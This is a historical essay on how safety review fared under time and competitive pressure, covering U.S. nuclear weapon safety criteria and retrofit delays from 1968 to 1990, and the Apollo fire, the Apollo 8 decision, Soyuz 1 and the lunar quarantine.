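In 1967 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, began to question how the military worded its safety requirements. A typical requirement limited the chance that a failed part would cause an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million, but it was unclear whether this was per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. If the limit applied to each weapon, a stockpile of about 10,000 would have about a 1 in 100 chance of at least one explosion. Walske thought no official could defend that figure. Sandia's engineers told him they had meant one in a million per accident.

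On March 14, 1968, after talks with Sandia, Walske issued two limits, which engineers call the Walske criteria:

- **Normal conditions:** the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must be no more than 1 in a billion over the lifetime of each weapon.
- **Accidents:** the chance must be no more than 1 in a million each time a weapon is in an accident.

With 10,000 weapons, the first limit implies a risk of about 1 in 100,000 for the whole stockpile. If all 32 accidents had involved four weapons each, and every weapon had just met the second limit, the total chance of a nuclear explosion would have been about 1 in 8,000. Most of the weapons in those accidents were older designs that did not meet the limit, so the real risk was probably higher.

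Engineers cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a million by testing alone. To be 95% confident that a device fails no more than once in a million accidents, they would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Wolfgang gives a lower estimate of tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, but even that is more than factories would ever make for the weapons themselves. Donnell adds that such tests destroy the hardware, that some of the conditions are impossible to reproduce in any facility, and that nobody can list every possible accident.

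Engineers therefore use two devices, both of which must fail before the firing signal can get through. If each fails in 1 of 1,000 accidents, and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 of 1,000,000. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is much easier to check than 1 in a million, since about 3,000 trials without a failure would be enough. In normal conditions, a third device of the same quality lowers the chance to 1 in a billion.

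The weak point is the word "independent". Suppose that a fraction *b* of each device's failures have a cause, such as a fierce fire, that also defeats the other device. If each device fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)². With *p* at 1 in 1,000, even a small overlap breaks the limit:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both devices fail |
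|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 2 in a million |
| 1% | 11 in a million |
| 10% | 101 in a million |

Testing each device separately would not reveal such an overlap. Plummer and Greenwood write that designers generally use two different kinds of mechanism so that one cause is less likely to defeat both. The designers would also like to separate other parts of the two systems, but often lack the space.

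Stevens criticized a similar calculation about one-point safety. In about 1967, people in the program accepted that a weapon might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a nuclear explosion if its explosive went off at one particular point. They reasoned that perhaps 1 in 1,000 accidents would start at that point, so the overall risk was still one in a million. Stevens objected that multiplying estimates hides the errors in each. The estimate of how often an accident would start at that point was little more than a guess. A new standard in April 1968 required the chance of a nuclear explosion to be no more than one in a million whichever single point the explosive went off at, which seems to rule out accepting a higher risk at one point because accidents rarely start there.

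### Designing for accidents nobody has imagined

In the 1950s, engineers built elaborate models of how weapons would behave in accidents. They assumed, for example, that solder would melt in a fire and break the electrical circuit. After the accidents of the 1960s, Sandia tested burned and damaged parts and found that they behaved unpredictably. Plummer and Greenwood describe the earlier mistake as expecting the accident itself to create a safety device out of charred insulation or melted solder.

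Sandia replaced these assumptions with three design principles. *Isolation* means putting a barrier around the parts that trigger the weapon, so that stray energy from lightning or a broken power line can't reach them. *Incompatibility* means that the barrier opens only for a signal so unusual that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce it. *Inoperability* deals with the common cause that worried engineers most, a fire hot enough to destroy every lock. Designers choose a part the weapon can't work without and make it fail permanently before the barrier does. Wolfgang compares this part to an ice cream bar next to a steel padlock, since the ice cream melts before the fire softens the lock.

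These principles don't require engineers to predict each accident, but someone has to check that a design follows them. At Sandia, a safety group with its own funding and management does the checking. Plummer and Greenwood note that the group lists where a weapon departs from the principles but does not rate it as acceptable or unacceptable, so that decision stays with the military and the Department of Energy.

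Independent reviewers could sometimes do more than advise. In 1967 Livermore was preparing to set off a nuclear device underground in New Mexico to release natural gas. The device was one-point safe only with a mechanical safeguard, which the test team planned to disable before lowering the device into the hole. Bob Reed, Sandia's member of the safety group, objected. The project postponed the test and changed the equipment so that the team could disable the safeguard underground. The test director attacked Reed personally and tried to have Sandia remove him from safety reviews, but Sandia refused. The case suggests that reviewers need protection from the people they delay. It is weaker evidence that they can get that protection in a race, because no rival was racing to release gas this way.

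Sandia was less tolerant of criticism aimed at itself. Tom Brumleve, an engineer at its California site, pointed out in a paper called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety" that far more of the staff worked on making weapons reliable than on making them safe. Managers recalled the copies and kept one on file. Stevens, who reviewed the paper, thought it ignored Sandia's achievements and could have damaged the laboratory's influence. But managers couldn't ignore the argument it started. In February 1968 they included Brumleve in what Stevens believes was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety. Walske had also consulted Brumleve about the new criteria. Sandia soon created a larger safety department and put Stevens in charge.

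Walske wrote in his letter that he did not expect the new limits to add time or cost to weapon development, which must have made them easier to accept. The limits applied to future weapons. The first weapon with the improved electrical isolation entered service in 1977, nine years after the letter, while many older weapons stayed in use.

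## Why known weapon hazards stayed in service from 1974 to 1990

By 1974 Sandia's engineers had turned their new design principles into a safety system for future weapons. Older weapons were harder to fix because Sandia could not recall them. The armed services held the weapons, the Department of Defense decided how to use them, and a civilian agency (the Atomic Energy Commission, and eventually the Department of Energy) paid for changes to them. Sandia's engineers could only warn these organizations of the danger and appeal to them to act, which they did for almost sixteen years.

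### The Fowler letter

Bob Peurifoy, who had added switches to missile warheads in the 1950s, became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had reviewed the stockpile using what Sandia had learned from burned and broken parts. Stevens writes that Peurifoy considered aircraft-carried weapons a high risk. Crews kept many of them on quick reaction alert, loaded on aircraft that could take off at short notice. Peurifoy wanted to fit the new safety system to four older types of bomb.

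His vice president, Glenn Fowler, agreed and arranged a briefing for Sandia's top managers in February 1974. Their reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Two other vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued successfully against a retrofit. They said that it would suggest Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the laboratory should spend its resources on research.

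In April, Fowler and Peurifoy briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who oversaw weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission, but he did not take up the proposal. Fowler then put his warning in a letter to Graves on November 15, 1974, and proposed a ten-year program to retire or retrofit seven types of weapon and replace four others. He wanted the commission to recommend that, in the meantime, these weapons stay on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". The secretary of defense could take a weapon off alert with an order, without the money and factory time that a retrofit needed.

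Stevens writes that the response was mostly to delay by demanding detailed studies. Graves and Don Cotter, a former Sandia employee who had become the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons, came to see parts that had been through fires and crashes. Stevens writes that they reacted so angrily that "their comments defied reason". But he admired the main study that followed, in 1975 and 1976. In it, experts from the armed services and the laboratories rated how each weapon would respond to accidents, which gave both departments a common basis for setting priorities.

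### Briefings and missing money

In 1977 Richard Brodie, a retired Air Force colonel on Sandia's staff, used that study to draw up a schedule of repairs that the existing weapons factories could meet. The Pentagon endorsed the goal in March 1979 but preferred to wait for replacements, and it insisted that retrofits not interfere with the production of new weapons. It accepted two of the proposed retrofits, asked for more studies of ten other weapon systems and excluded seventeen. In April 1980 Sandia's president told a House committee that the budget did not fund the program. The technical means had been available since 1973, and a presidential task group later found it "distressing that it took until 1984 to begin modifying weapons", according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990).

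Sandia's engineers kept giving briefings, where they showed charred circuit boards from their tests. NukeWatch's *Tribute preview* (2019), a summary of a memorial document about Peurifoy, puts the total audience at more than 5,000. Stevens estimated in mid-1985 that only about 800 of the roughly 2,200 people briefed by then came from outside Sandia.

The briefings did lead to some cheaper improvements. After Peurifoy briefed the Air Force's inspector general, Howard Leaf, in January 1981, the Air Force improved firefighting at bomber bases and changed how alert crews started B-52 engines. In September 1980, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons had burned on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

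Leaf also asked a consultant, Harold Smith, to check Sandia's central claim that older weapons would behave unpredictably in an accident. Smith disagreed because he thought damaged circuits would short out and make the weapon harmless. Stevens calls this naive, since Sandia's tests had shown otherwise, but Smith's view gave officials a technical reason to wait. Some of them may have sincerely doubted the danger.

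### The SRAM-A missile

By 1988 the dispute centered on the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile that bombers carried on alert. In February Peurifoy asked the Department of Energy to arrange a briefing for the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinated weapons policy between the Energy and Defense departments, but nobody replied. In March Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, took the matter to the Energy Department's undersecretary, who agreed that it was serious and that both secretaries should have heard about it.

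The Department of Energy also hired Gordon Moe, an executive at a defense contractor, to lead a review of how it managed weapon safety, with Peurifoy as technical adviser. In July 1988 Moe's panel concluded that "attention to safety has waned" and that the risk of an accident would remain unacceptably high until the government resolved the issues Sandia and others had raised. The panel proposed a committee to bring safety problems to the council, but the council took more than a year to create one.

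In early 1989, shortly before he left Sandia, Welber signed a letter about the missile. He softened the draft and sent it to a lower-ranking official than his staff had proposed because he wanted to protect the laboratory's relationship with the office it reported to. The official did not answer.

Luckily for Sandia, Senator John Glenn of Ohio was then in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, and on April 26 the two men spent half a day at the laboratory. After Peurifoy's briefing, Glenn asked whether the new secretary of energy, James Watkins, knew about the problem. Glenn was about to visit a weapons plant with Watkins and said he would raise it.

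The department rehired Moe to brief Watkins and the secretary of defense, Dick Cheney. Moe insisted that Peurifoy attend. Peurifoy's boss was Narath, who had opposed the retrofits in 1974 and was now Sandia's president. Narath refused to approve the travel money and wanted Peurifoy at a staff meeting instead, but relented after some discussion. The U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapons Surety Annual Report to The President* (1989) dates a briefing of both secretaries to July 13, 1989, and credits it with the creation of the safety committee.

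The new committee did not settle the matter. Stevens writes that its members split along departmental lines, and the Pentagon had far more votes. Junior officers in both departments had resisted mentioning the SRAM-A in the previous year's report to the president, but the final version listed it as a major issue. In the 1989 report, Cheney and Watkins told the president that removing the missile was "desired", but that they would not have enough replacements until the late 1990s. In the meantime, they relied on extra precautions and another study.

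In the spring of 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told congressional committees that they were concerned about the missile. In late May R. Jeffrey Smith reported in the *Washington Post* that the Pentagon had decided to keep it on alert. Cheney ordered the missile off alert on June 8. The joint study, finished in July, found its safety inadequate, and in December, with the replacement still years away, Cheney made the order permanent.

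Stevens had campaigned for the retrofits himself and concedes that others might interpret these events differently. But Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) also write in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* that the missile came off alert "following public disclosure of the safety concern".

### What the Drell panel told Congress

The House and Senate armed services committees asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review weapon safety. None was hostile to the weapons program, and Foster had once directed the Livermore laboratory. They reported in December 1990 that only 52% of the stockpile had the modern safety system at the start of that year. The rest did not meet the limits Carl Walske had set in 1968. Only 25% of the stockpile had insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a crash and scatter plutonium.

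Drell and colleagues called the safety system relatively simple and inexpensive, and they saw no technical reason to delay putting it in every weapon. They believed the government had been slow to modify existing weapons because it spent its limited budget on new ones first.

The panel praised the armed services for their care in handling weapons but objected to how the government judged safety. The service that used a weapon always chaired the groups that reviewed it, and most members reported to that service. The new safety committee had a similar problem, because some members outranked its chairman, a one-star admiral. The panel called this a "career threatening" conflict of interest and wanted to open the post to civilians.

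The panel wanted the secretaries of defense and energy to hear about any serious doubt before they approved a weapon. Teams of critics from outside the group developing each weapon would look for flaws and could take unresolved disputes directly to the secretaries. A small committee of experienced civilians and retired officers, similar to NASA's existing outside safety panel, would also report to both secretaries. The directors of the weapons laboratories could go directly to the secretaries in exceptional cases.

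The panel also proposed that people who wanted to deploy a weapon should have to show that it was safe. For years officials had kept weapons in service because nobody could prove that they were unsafe. The Department of Energy had moved toward requiring proof of safety in 1989, when it decided that it could no longer confirm that some older weapons met the safety standards.

### How much of the delay came from competition

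Cost explains some of the delay in retrofitting weapons. In their 1989 report, the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy blamed tight budgets, spending on environmental and health problems, and outdated factories. But cost poorly explains why the SRAM-A stayed on alert, because removing it required no new hardware.

The managers rejected Peurifoy's proposal in 1974, and Welber softened his letter in 1989, because they were concerned about Sandia's reputation and its relationship with the government. A laboratory could have these motives even if its country had no foreign rival.

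Secrecy kept the public from asking questions and, for years, helped officials keep the problem at lower levels of government. But it can't explain why both secretaries left the missile on alert for the last eleven months, when they knew about it.

The bombers were on alert because of the rivalry with the Soviet Union, which also made new weapons seem more urgent than repairs to old ones. The rivalry's effect is clearest in the Trident II, a submarine missile. In 1983 officials chose conventional explosive for its warhead over insensitive explosive, which is safer but heavier for the same energy. Using the safer explosive would have meant giving up perhaps 10% of the missile's range, one of its eight warheads or some of each warhead's power. Officials also thought the safety benefit was slight, since the Navy handled these missiles in isolated places, but they rejected the safer design largely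 to keep a military advantage.

If competition had caused most of the delay, Sandia's appeals should have been more successful when relations with the Soviet Union improved. Fowler wrote his letter in 1974, during a period of détente, without success. The SRAM-A came off alert as the Cold War was ending, which probably made the decision easier. But Cheney and Watkins were still waiting for a replacement after the Berlin Wall fell, and Cheney acted within weeks of the press reports. Their departments could also act quickly on other hazards, and the House Armed Services Committee called their response to one in nuclear artillery shells exemplary.

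Competition therefore explains why the weapons were on alert and why repairs had a low priority. It is a much weaker explanation for why a warning that Sandia's managers heard in February 1974 took fifteen years to reach the two people who could act on it. The engineers had time and information but no authority, so the case fails the third of the four questions. The case also weakens the prediction that review survives when an accident would hurt the racer, since the Air Force's own crews were among those most at risk.

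### Did waiting work?

No accidental nuclear explosion occurred during these years, and no American weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since 1968. That record is weak evidence that the old weapons were safe. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had been 1% a year, which no official would have accepted, the country would still have had an 85% chance of going sixteen years without one.

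A better defense of the Pentagon's policy is that it eventually worked. New weapons were built with the safer design. Stevens writes that only three retrofit programs went ahead, but that early retirements and changes in deployment met some of the other goals over time. Retrofitting an old bomb could also waste money if the bomb was about to be retired. But this argument, which Cook and Narath had made in 1974, depended on replacements arriving on time. In 1989, officials still expected to wait most of a decade to replace the SRAM-A.

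A new weapon could also lose much of its protection in service. In 1977 the Air Force prepared to put a new bomb on the F-4, an older fighter that could not send the bomb the right signals after takeoff. Crews would therefore bypass one of the bomb's two safety devices during loading and leave it bypassed throughout the alert. Sandia objected, and the Department of Energy told the laboratory to stop writing directly to its headquarters office on such matters. In a later review, Sandia's representative argued that crews should wait until the last opportunity before takeoff to bypass the device. The laboratory did not press the disagreement after that, partly because the F-4 was about to lose its nuclear role.

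### The value of an outside route

Sandia's appeal succeeded after it reached people who did not depend on Sandia or the Pentagon for their careers. Glenn and the *Post* could make it harder for Cheney and Watkins to leave the problem to their subordinates, though they could not order the missile off alert. Outsiders could not have done this alone, because they relied on years of tests and studies by people with security clearances. The joint study that confirmed the danger was already under way when the story broke.

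Not everyone who helped was safe from retaliation. Moe's persistence apparently annoyed his firm's military customers, and Stevens reports that Moe left the company and returned only some years later.

A permanent route to senior officials would have been more reliable than a chance visit from a senator, but it would also have needed protection. In mid-1994 the Nuclear Weapons Council merged its safety committee with another to save time. Richard Hahn, an original member from the Department of Energy, had warned that the merger would cripple work on safety.

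## Safety review and lunar quarantine in the Apollo program

In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA spent the next eight years trying to do it ahead of the Soviet Union. NASA had to review the danger that astronauts might die in a faulty spacecraft and the danger that they might bring back lunar microbes that could harm life on Earth. It handled both under the same deadline, but delayed the program only for spacecraft safety.

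### The fire of January 1967

On January 27, 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were on the launch pad in Florida, rehearsing the countdown for the first crewed Apollo flight, due the next month. The mission is now known as Apollo 1, or 204 in official documents. The sealed cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely. A fire started at 6:31 p.m., probably from an electrical arc near the floor. It used up the oxygen in about 25 seconds, and all three men suffocated.

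The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut, and it took at least 90 seconds to remove. Engineers had considered a faster hatch but feared that it might open by accident in space. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) treats this choice as an attempt to balance one risk against another. The engineers gave too little weight to escape from a fire because they believed they had removed every source of ignition.

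Nobody had prepared for a rescue because nobody had classified the test as hazardous, according to the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*. The first firefighters took about nine minutes to arrive and the first doctor about twelve. NASA had paid for research on fires in oxygen, but the senators concluded that people had become complacent because the earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had used pure oxygen without a disaster.

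Preparations for the test also showed signs of haste. NASA issued 209 pages of revised test procedures at 5:30 p.m. the day before the fire and four more pages the next morning. The board found that these late revisions kept the test team from learning the procedures properly but did not cause the accident. The contractor, North American Aviation, had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make. NASA and contractor staff were supposed to sign a list of conditions before the test began, but they agreed orally to go ahead without finishing it.

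James Webb, NASA's administrator, gave the clearest evidence that the schedule had limited safety work. He told senators in November 1967 that the redesigned spacecraft included improvements that NASA knew about at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". The fire therefore counts against the prediction that review survives a race when an accident would hurt the racer itself. NASA had strong reasons to protect its crews, but it had not recognized the danger before the fire.

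### Twenty months without a crew

Webb set up the review board on the day of the fire. Six of its eight members worked for NASA, including the chairman, Floyd Thompson, who directed one of the agency's research centers, and the astronaut Frank Borman. Webb wanted people who already understood the spacecraft. Although most members were investigating their own employer, the Senate committee judged the investigation objective and cited its harsh findings about NASA's management. The board organized 21 panels, had the spacecraft taken apart piece by piece, and reported in under ten weeks.

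NASA then removed as much combustible material from the cabin as it could, which the senators considered the most important change. Engineers designed a hatch that opened quickly and outward, and added emergency oxygen and a way to fight fires. They used full-scale mock-ups to test how fire would spread. NASA replaced the pure oxygen used on the launch pad with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. It also created a flight safety office independent of the program office, and promised that no crew would fly until the astronauts were satisfied.

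The work took longer than NASA expected. In May 1967 NASA planned to fly a crew around March 1968, but it postponed the flight to May and then to the summer. Apollo 7 carried three astronauts into orbit on October 11, 1968, about 20 months after Grissom's crew had been due to fly. NASA's estimate of the program's total cost rose by $472 million, or about 2%, mostly because of the longer schedule.

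Congress accepted the delay. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences called the target date essential to managing the program but said that safety had to come first, even if that meant missing it. Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that a landing in the 1970s would not be a political or technical disaster. Webb's managers could therefore delay the schedule without expecting their funders in Congress to punish them.

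The review probably delayed the Moon landing by less than the full 20 months. The Saturn V, the rocket that would carry crews to the Moon, did not make its first test flight until November 1967, and the lunar lander was still behind schedule in the summer of 1968. The landing would have had to wait for both even without the fire.

### An outside safety panel

The Senate hearings revealed that in December 1965 Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo program, had sent North American a severe critique of its management, and that NASA had not told Congress. NASA's witnesses said that the problems in the critique had not led to the fire, and nobody proved otherwise. Brooke and Percy were still disturbed that, without the fire, Congress might never have learned of the contractor's failings.

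Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in a law of August 21, 1967. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)* describes its job as reviewing the safety studies and operating plans that NASA referred to it, and advising on hazards and on whether safety standards were good enough. Drell and colleagues later used the panel as a model for safety review of nuclear weapons. Because the panel existed by law, an administrator who disliked its advice could not abolish it. But it had no power to stop a launch, so the decision to fly stayed with the people who ran the program.

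### How NASA decided to send Apollo 8 to the Moon

NASA made those decisions through readiness reviews. In a flight readiness review, the managers responsible for the rocket, the spacecraft, the launch site, mission control and the crew meet a senior official shortly before launch. Each manager presents test results and unresolved problems, and certifies that his or her part is ready. Any of them can hold up the flight by refusing to certify, and the senior official can refuse even if everyone else agrees. The meeting's value depends on whether people report bad news and whether there is still time to act on it.

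The 1968 decision about Apollo 8 was made in much the same way, though it involved more than whether the hardware was ready. NASA had planned to test the lunar lander in Earth orbit on that flight, but the lander was behind schedule. On August 9, George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending a crew to the Moon without it. NASA's *50 Years Ago* reports that officials from its three human spaceflight centers met that day and found no technical obstacle, though they thought the flight would be challenging.

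Phillips wanted to keep the idea secret until NASA's leaders had decided. *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's own history of the spacecraft, records that the planners used the cover name "Sam's Budget Exercise." They planned to settle their recommendation on August 14, while Webb and George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight, were at a United Nations conference in Vienna.

On August 19 NASA announced that Apollo 8 would fly without a lander. Earth orbit was the basic plan, but NASA kept more ambitious options open so that engineers could prepare for a flight to the Moon while it waited for the results of Apollo 7 to make a final decision. The most important test on Apollo 7 was of the spacecraft's main engine, because if that engine failed in lunar orbit, the crew could not come home. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, another NASA history, the engine fired eight times on Apollo 7 without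 a failure.

On November 11 Thomas Paine, who had become acting administrator when Webb retired in October, questioned the people responsible for each part of the mission:

| Part of the mission | Who answered for it | What Paine needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V rocket | Lee James | Had engineers fixed the faults from its last flight? |
| Spacecraft | George Low | Had its engine and other systems worked on Apollo 7? |
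| Mission control | Christopher Kraft | Were the software and controllers ready for a flight to the Moon? |
| Launch site | Rocco Petrone | Could the launch team be ready in December? |
| Tracking network | Gerald Truszynski | Would the network be ready? |
| Military support | Vincent Huston | Could the Defense Department support the flight? |
| Crew | Frank Borman | Did the astronauts want to go? |

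Paine also heard from the directors of the three centers. He approved the flight the same day, about six weeks before launch. The crew left on December 21, orbited the Moon on Christmas Eve and returned safely.

NASA strengthened the process by setting a demanding test before committing to the lunar mission and by keeping a less ambitious mission in reserve, which made it easier to say no. It took the same approach during the flight. If checks in Earth orbit had gone badly, the crew would have stayed there, and if a later check had failed, they could have flown around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. Because Apollo 7 went so well, nobody knows whether Paine would have turned down the lunar mission after a worse result.

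The flight was still very risky. In January 1968 NASA was planning three Saturn V flights without a crew, but it made only two. On the second, in April, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. Borman's crew flew on the third rocket. They also had no lander to use as a lifeboat. In 1970 the crew of Apollo 13 survived an explosion on the way to the Moon because they could use their lander's engine and oxygen.

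People disagree about how much the Soviet Union influenced the decision. Borman wrote in 1988 that Deke Slayton, who was in charge of the astronauts, told him in early August that the CIA had just learned of a Soviet plan to fly around the Moon before the end of the year. By Borman's account, Slayton gave this as the reason for changing the mission. But The Space Review notes that many claims of direct Soviet influence come from memoirs and interviews, without supporting documents. Smithsonian Magazine's *To Boldly Go* offers Borman some support, reporting that released records show the CIA regularly briefed Webb on Soviet plans.

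The Soviet Union sent an uncrewed spacecraft, Zond 5, around the Moon in September. This was too late to have inspired Low's proposal, but it may have influenced Paine in November, as NASA suggests. The lander's delay and Kennedy's deadline gave Low enough reason to propose the flight without any intelligence about a rival. At most, then, competition encouraged NASA to attempt something bolder, and its managers still demanded evidence before they agreed.

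### Soyuz 1

The Soviet Union flew its new spacecraft, Soyuz 1, less than three months after the Apollo fire. It had not put anyone in space since March 1965, and the United States had flown ten crewed Gemini missions in the meantime. Under the ambitious Soviet plan, Vladimir Komarov would launch alone, a second Soyuz would follow with three men, and two of them would cross to Komarov's craft after the two spacecraft docked.

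Soviet engineers had attempted three uncrewed tests of the spacecraft between November 1966 and February 1967, and all had failed seriously. A State Commission of officials and designers approved the flight anyway. Komarov took off on April 23, 1967. One of his two solar panels did not open, and the commission canceled the second launch. When he came back the next day, his main parachute stayed in its container and the reserve tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground. The second spacecraft had the same design, so the cancellation may well have saved its crew.

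Much of the popular story about the flight comes from a retired KGB officer's recollections, published three decades later, and specialists in Soviet space history doubt it. In that story, engineers listed 203 faults in a memo that Yuri Gagarin, the first man in space, tried to get to the Soviet leadership. Komarov knew he would die but flew because Gagarin, his backup, would otherwise have taken his place. It is also uncertain how hard political leaders pressed for a launch before May Day. The case against the decision to launch doesn't depend on the story or on the political pressure, because the commission knew that all three tests had failed.

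The Soviet Union also held a formal meeting at which the people responsible approved the flight. The commission sent up a man after three failures, whereas Paine waited for a success. But NASA had been just as careless in January 1967, and it is hard to say whether it would have been so demanding in 1968 if three of its astronauts had not died.

The crash also took some of the pressure off NASA. No Soviet crew flew again until October 26, 1968, two weeks after the launch of Apollo 7, so for most of the 20 months NASA spent rebuilding its spacecraft, the Soviet Union was not flying people either. The Soviets continued uncrewed flights, and American officials could not know when crewed flights would resume. Still, NASA's long delay is weaker evidence of how it would have behaved with a rival close to success.

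### The committee that guarded against lunar microbes

Most scientists doubted that anything lived on the Moon, but in 1960 a board of the National Academy of Sciences advised NASA to take precautions. In 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that lunar microbes might multiply explosively on Earth and cause disease or crowd out native life. Carter (2001), in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*, writes that NASA gave the danger little attention until Senator Margaret Chase Smith raised it at a budget hearing in 1963.

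In 1964 scientists and government agencies held a conference on the problem. According to Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck*, a 2023 study in the journal *Isis* by Georgetown historian Dagomar Degroot found that the scientists thought a quarantine was both necessary and futile. They thought people would probably fail to contain a microscopic organism but might slow its escape long enough to develop a countermeasure.

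The Public Health Service had power over NASA because it could refuse to let returning astronauts into the country. In 1965 one of its officials, James Goddard, threatened to do so unless NASA changed its recovery plans. He thought an effective quarantine might cost $50 million. NASA's managers conceded that they were "morally obligated to prevent any possible contamination of the earth".

NASA helped set up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination in 1966 so that it could deal with all the interested agencies at once. Back contamination means bringing organisms to Earth from space. *Restricted by Whom* (Pugel, 2017) lists eleven members: six from NASA, two from the Public Health Service (one of them the chairman), and one each from the Department of Agriculture, the Department of the Interior and the National Academy of Sciences.

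NASA wanted the committee only to advise. The regulators insisted that it do more than that and had the word "advisory" removed from its name. But in August 1967 they agreed not to take any action affecting the lunar program unless every agency on the committee recommended it. NASA was one of those agencies, so it could veto any such action. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might weaken containment, except where the safety of the mission required it.

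The committee therefore had more than three years and considerable expertise, but it could not stop the program. Its members could refuse to certify the quarantine, which would have embarrassed NASA, and some threatened to do so.

### A laboratory that was not ready

NASA planned to isolate the astronauts for 21 days after their first exposure to lunar material. They would travel from the recovery ship to Houston in a sealed trailer and then stay in the new Lunar Receiving Laboratory. Technicians there would work behind barriers, exposing plants, animals and living cells to lunar dust and watching for harm.

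The building served two purposes that conflicted from the start. Geologists wanted quick access to uncontaminated rocks, while biologists wanted to contain any lunar organisms. The laboratory's manager, Persa Bell, openly considered quarantine a waste of time and money. In December 1968 an inspection team found 140 deficiencies. During a full rehearsal in March 1969, no laboratory completed its work without a break in containment.

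On April 7 the committee's chairman, David Sencer, told NASA that the regulators could not certify the laboratory without drastic changes, and he listed 22. In response, NASA assigned a trusted engineer, Richard Johnston, to fix the problems, and he brought in mission planners to write proper procedures. The committee therefore changed how the laboratory worked, although NASA never postponed a launch for it.

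Nobody checked the repairs rigorously. The leader of the December inspection had suggested testing the laboratory with the microbe that causes Q fever, which makes people ill for days but rarely kills them. NASA's managers objected strongly, and the committee also advised against using dangerous microbes. Inspectors visited in late May, but Carter reports that none returned to confirm that NASA had made the changes they wanted. The people in charge of each area signed certificates saying that it was ready. Paine had questioned his managers while he could still cancel the flight to the Moon, but the last certificate was signed less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 landed in the Pacific.

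### Opening the hatch at sea

The biggest dispute was about splashdown. NASA had considered lifting the unopened spacecraft onto the recovery ship with the crew inside, so that nothing could escape into the ocean. Its recovery team thought this too dangerous because the spacecraft was heavy and Grissom had nearly drowned in 1961 when his Mercury capsule sank. Slayton also refused to put filters on the vents, because the cabin would get too hot and fill with too much carbon dioxide within about ten to twelve minutes.

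Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy of Sciences, argued that venting and opening the spacecraft made the rest of the quarantine pointless. He wrote that Apollo was "moving at a pace which we can not stop". Sencer also protested in writing but accepted NASA's plan for the first landing, calling the remaining risk theoretical and acceptable. Carter thinks Sencer did not want to be remembered as the man who kept America from reaching the Moon by the end of the decade.

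The committee approved a compromise by telephone on May 19, 1969. The crew would vacuum up lunar dust on the way home, and the air system would filter out particles. After landing, swimmers would pass sealed garments in to the astronauts and spray disinfectant around the hatch.

The astronauts followed this plan on July 24. The spacecraft vented on the way down, and the crew opened the hatch in the ocean. *Apollo 11 Moon Landing Had a Plan for Lunar Germs* quotes an interview in which crew member Michael Collins joked about the flaw: "All the damn germs come out!" The astronauts also later found saltwater inside their garments, which suggests that the garments leaked.

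More failures followed in Houston. A technician got black dust on his hand from film that Buzz Aldrin had dropped on the lunar surface, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. On August 1 a glove ruptured in a vacuum chamber and sent two technicians into quarantine. Four days later a leaking sterilizer exposed four more people. Carter counts these six, while Degroot found that 24 workers were exposed in the weeks after the crew's return, Deccan Herald reports. The two may be counting different kinds of exposure. The emergency plans would also have required doctors to break isolation if an astronaut became seriously ill, just when a lunar infection was most likely.

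### What officials told the public

NASA's deputy administrator told Congress in 1966 that the agency "must not take any risks" with contamination. In late 1968, after magazines began to write about the laboratory, its staff said at a press conference that they were taking every precaution. They also said, correctly, that the odds against a lunar infection were enormous.

Degroot concludes that officials also overstated their ability to contain any lunar organism. They knew from tests and inspections that equipment cracked, leaked and flooded, and they largely hid the later failures from the public. IFLScience's *After Returning From The Moon, The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined* quotes Degroot as writing that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed". Carter is more favorable, writing that the laboratory worked well in use, though he considers it debatable whether it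 could have contained a dangerous organism.

A failed quarantine would have put everyone outside it at risk, and they could not object to weaknesses they had not heard about. The committee did see evidence that the equipment could fail, so secrecy limited public debate more than expert review.

In January 1970 the committee recommended ending quarantine for crews because two missions had brought back nothing harmful. The next month a board of the National Academy of Sciences found no reason to end it. NASA kept it for one more landing, Apollo 14, and dropped it in 1971. Quarantine therefore continued after the United States had won the race to the Moon in July 1969.

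### Why the crew got more protection

A crew's death could have lost NASA the race and perhaps ended the whole program. A lunar plague was very unlikely, and nearly all of its victims would have had no part in Apollo. This difference fits the prediction that racers review most carefully the accidents that would harm them.

One of the planning rules that Pugel lists was that preserving human life took precedence over maintaining quarantine. Since the quarantine also existed to protect human life, the rule in practice put the safety of the three astronauts ahead of a remote danger to everyone else.

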